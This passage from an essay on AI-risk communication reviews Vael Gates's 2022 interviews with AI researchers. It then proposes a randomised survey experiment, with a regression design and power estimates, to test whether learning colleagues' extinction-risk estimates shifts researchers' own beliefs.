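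Interviews with working AI researchers are more encouraging. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates spoke to 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and discussed their reactions. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports a follow-up five or six months later. Of the 86 contacted, 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new in their work because of it.

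A lasting effect on half of a group of experts would be far more than any consensus cue has achieved with anyone. But the researchers were describing their own reactions to the person who had interviewed them, and some may have said yes to be polite. Gates didn't interview a comparison group about something else. The question also didn't specify which way their views had changed, so someone whom the interview had reassured could answer yes. The answers are somewhat consistent, since people who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49).

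Researchers who considered working on AI safety mostly wanted to hear about projects close to their existing interests and skills. Gates concludes that people presenting the arguments should offer concrete research problems rather than general philosophical ideas. A survey result contains no such problems and could at most reassure a researcher that colleagues would respect the work.

### An experiment on AI researchers

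No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned machine-learning researchers to receive a consensus cue. Field's survey covered the effect of safety arguments on experts' views, not the effect of their colleagues' opinions. An experiment would be fairly simple to run, because surveys already reach these researchers and collect the figures needed for the cue.

The experiment would first ask researchers for their own estimate of extinction risk, then for a guess at their colleagues' median estimate and at the share of colleagues who said 10% or more. A random half would then see the real distribution of answers, worded fairly and giving both the median and the spread. The other half, the control group, would see a real result on an unrelated topic, such as when AI will be able to do some routine task. Everyone would then answer again, ideally after other questions that make the purpose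 less obvious.

Comparing the two halves' averages wouldn't be enough. Suppose that one researcher guesses that colleagues' median is 1% and another guesses 9%. When both learn that it is 5%, the first might become more worried and the second less. If the two kinds are equally common and move equally far, the average stays where it was and the cue appears to do nothing. The analysis should therefore relate each person's change to their surprise, the true median minus their guess:

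change in own estimate = a + k × told + b × surprise + c × (told × surprise)

Here "told" is 1 for people who saw the real figures and 0 for everyone else. The term with b captures any link between surprise and change that would have appeared without the real figures, for example because people who first answered carelessly gave more typical answers the second time. The main coefficient is c, the fraction of the surprise that passes into a person's own belief. If c is 0.1, someone who guessed 15% and learns that the real figure is 5% lowers their own estimate by one point because of the surprise. If c is zero, the surprise about their colleagues' views did not change researchers' own beliefs about AI.

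The experiment should also vary whose opinions the cue reports. Half of those who see real figures could see them for AI researchers in general and half for their own subfield, such as computer vision or reinforcement learning. Researchers can best judge the competence of colleagues in their subfield, but those colleagues' reading also overlaps the most, so their errors are probably the most strongly correlated. A researcher reasoning from the formula for independent opinions would therefore give subfield colleagues less weight than AI researchers in general, while one following the crowd would probably give them more.

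A subfield's median may differ from the whole field's, in which case researchers shown one would be reacting to a different number from those shown the other. The organisers could avoid this by comparing the groups only in subfields whose answers closely match the field's overall. Both groups would then see true and nearly the same figures, with different labels.

With as many respondents as the 2023 AI Impacts survey, each half would contain about 1,390 people. If first and second answers correlate at 0.9, that sample is large enough to detect an average effect of about d = 0.05, as small as the climate message's effect on worry. The comparison between the two labels would have about 690 people on each side, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.07. A survey the size of Michael and colleagues' would miss effects much smaller than d = 0.14.

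Running the experiment in two rounds would keep the figures current. Researchers would give their own estimates and guesses in the first round, and a few weeks later the organisers would show half of them what the whole group had said. The Forecasting Research Institute already questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, so it could add a version of this at little cost. However, its panel is much smaller than the AI Impacts sample, and its members may be more used to seeing forecasts than most experts are.

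A later follow-up should ask about behaviour as well as belief, such as whether researchers have discussed AI risk with colleagues, agreed to supervise a student's project on it, or signed anything about it. These outcomes are the most likely to change if researchers had kept quiet because they thought they were alone. It would also be worth asking everyone at the start whether colleagues' opinions ought to influence them. Most of the economists said that only content should count, and an experiment on AI researchers could check whether people who say this are less influenced by their colleagues' opinions.
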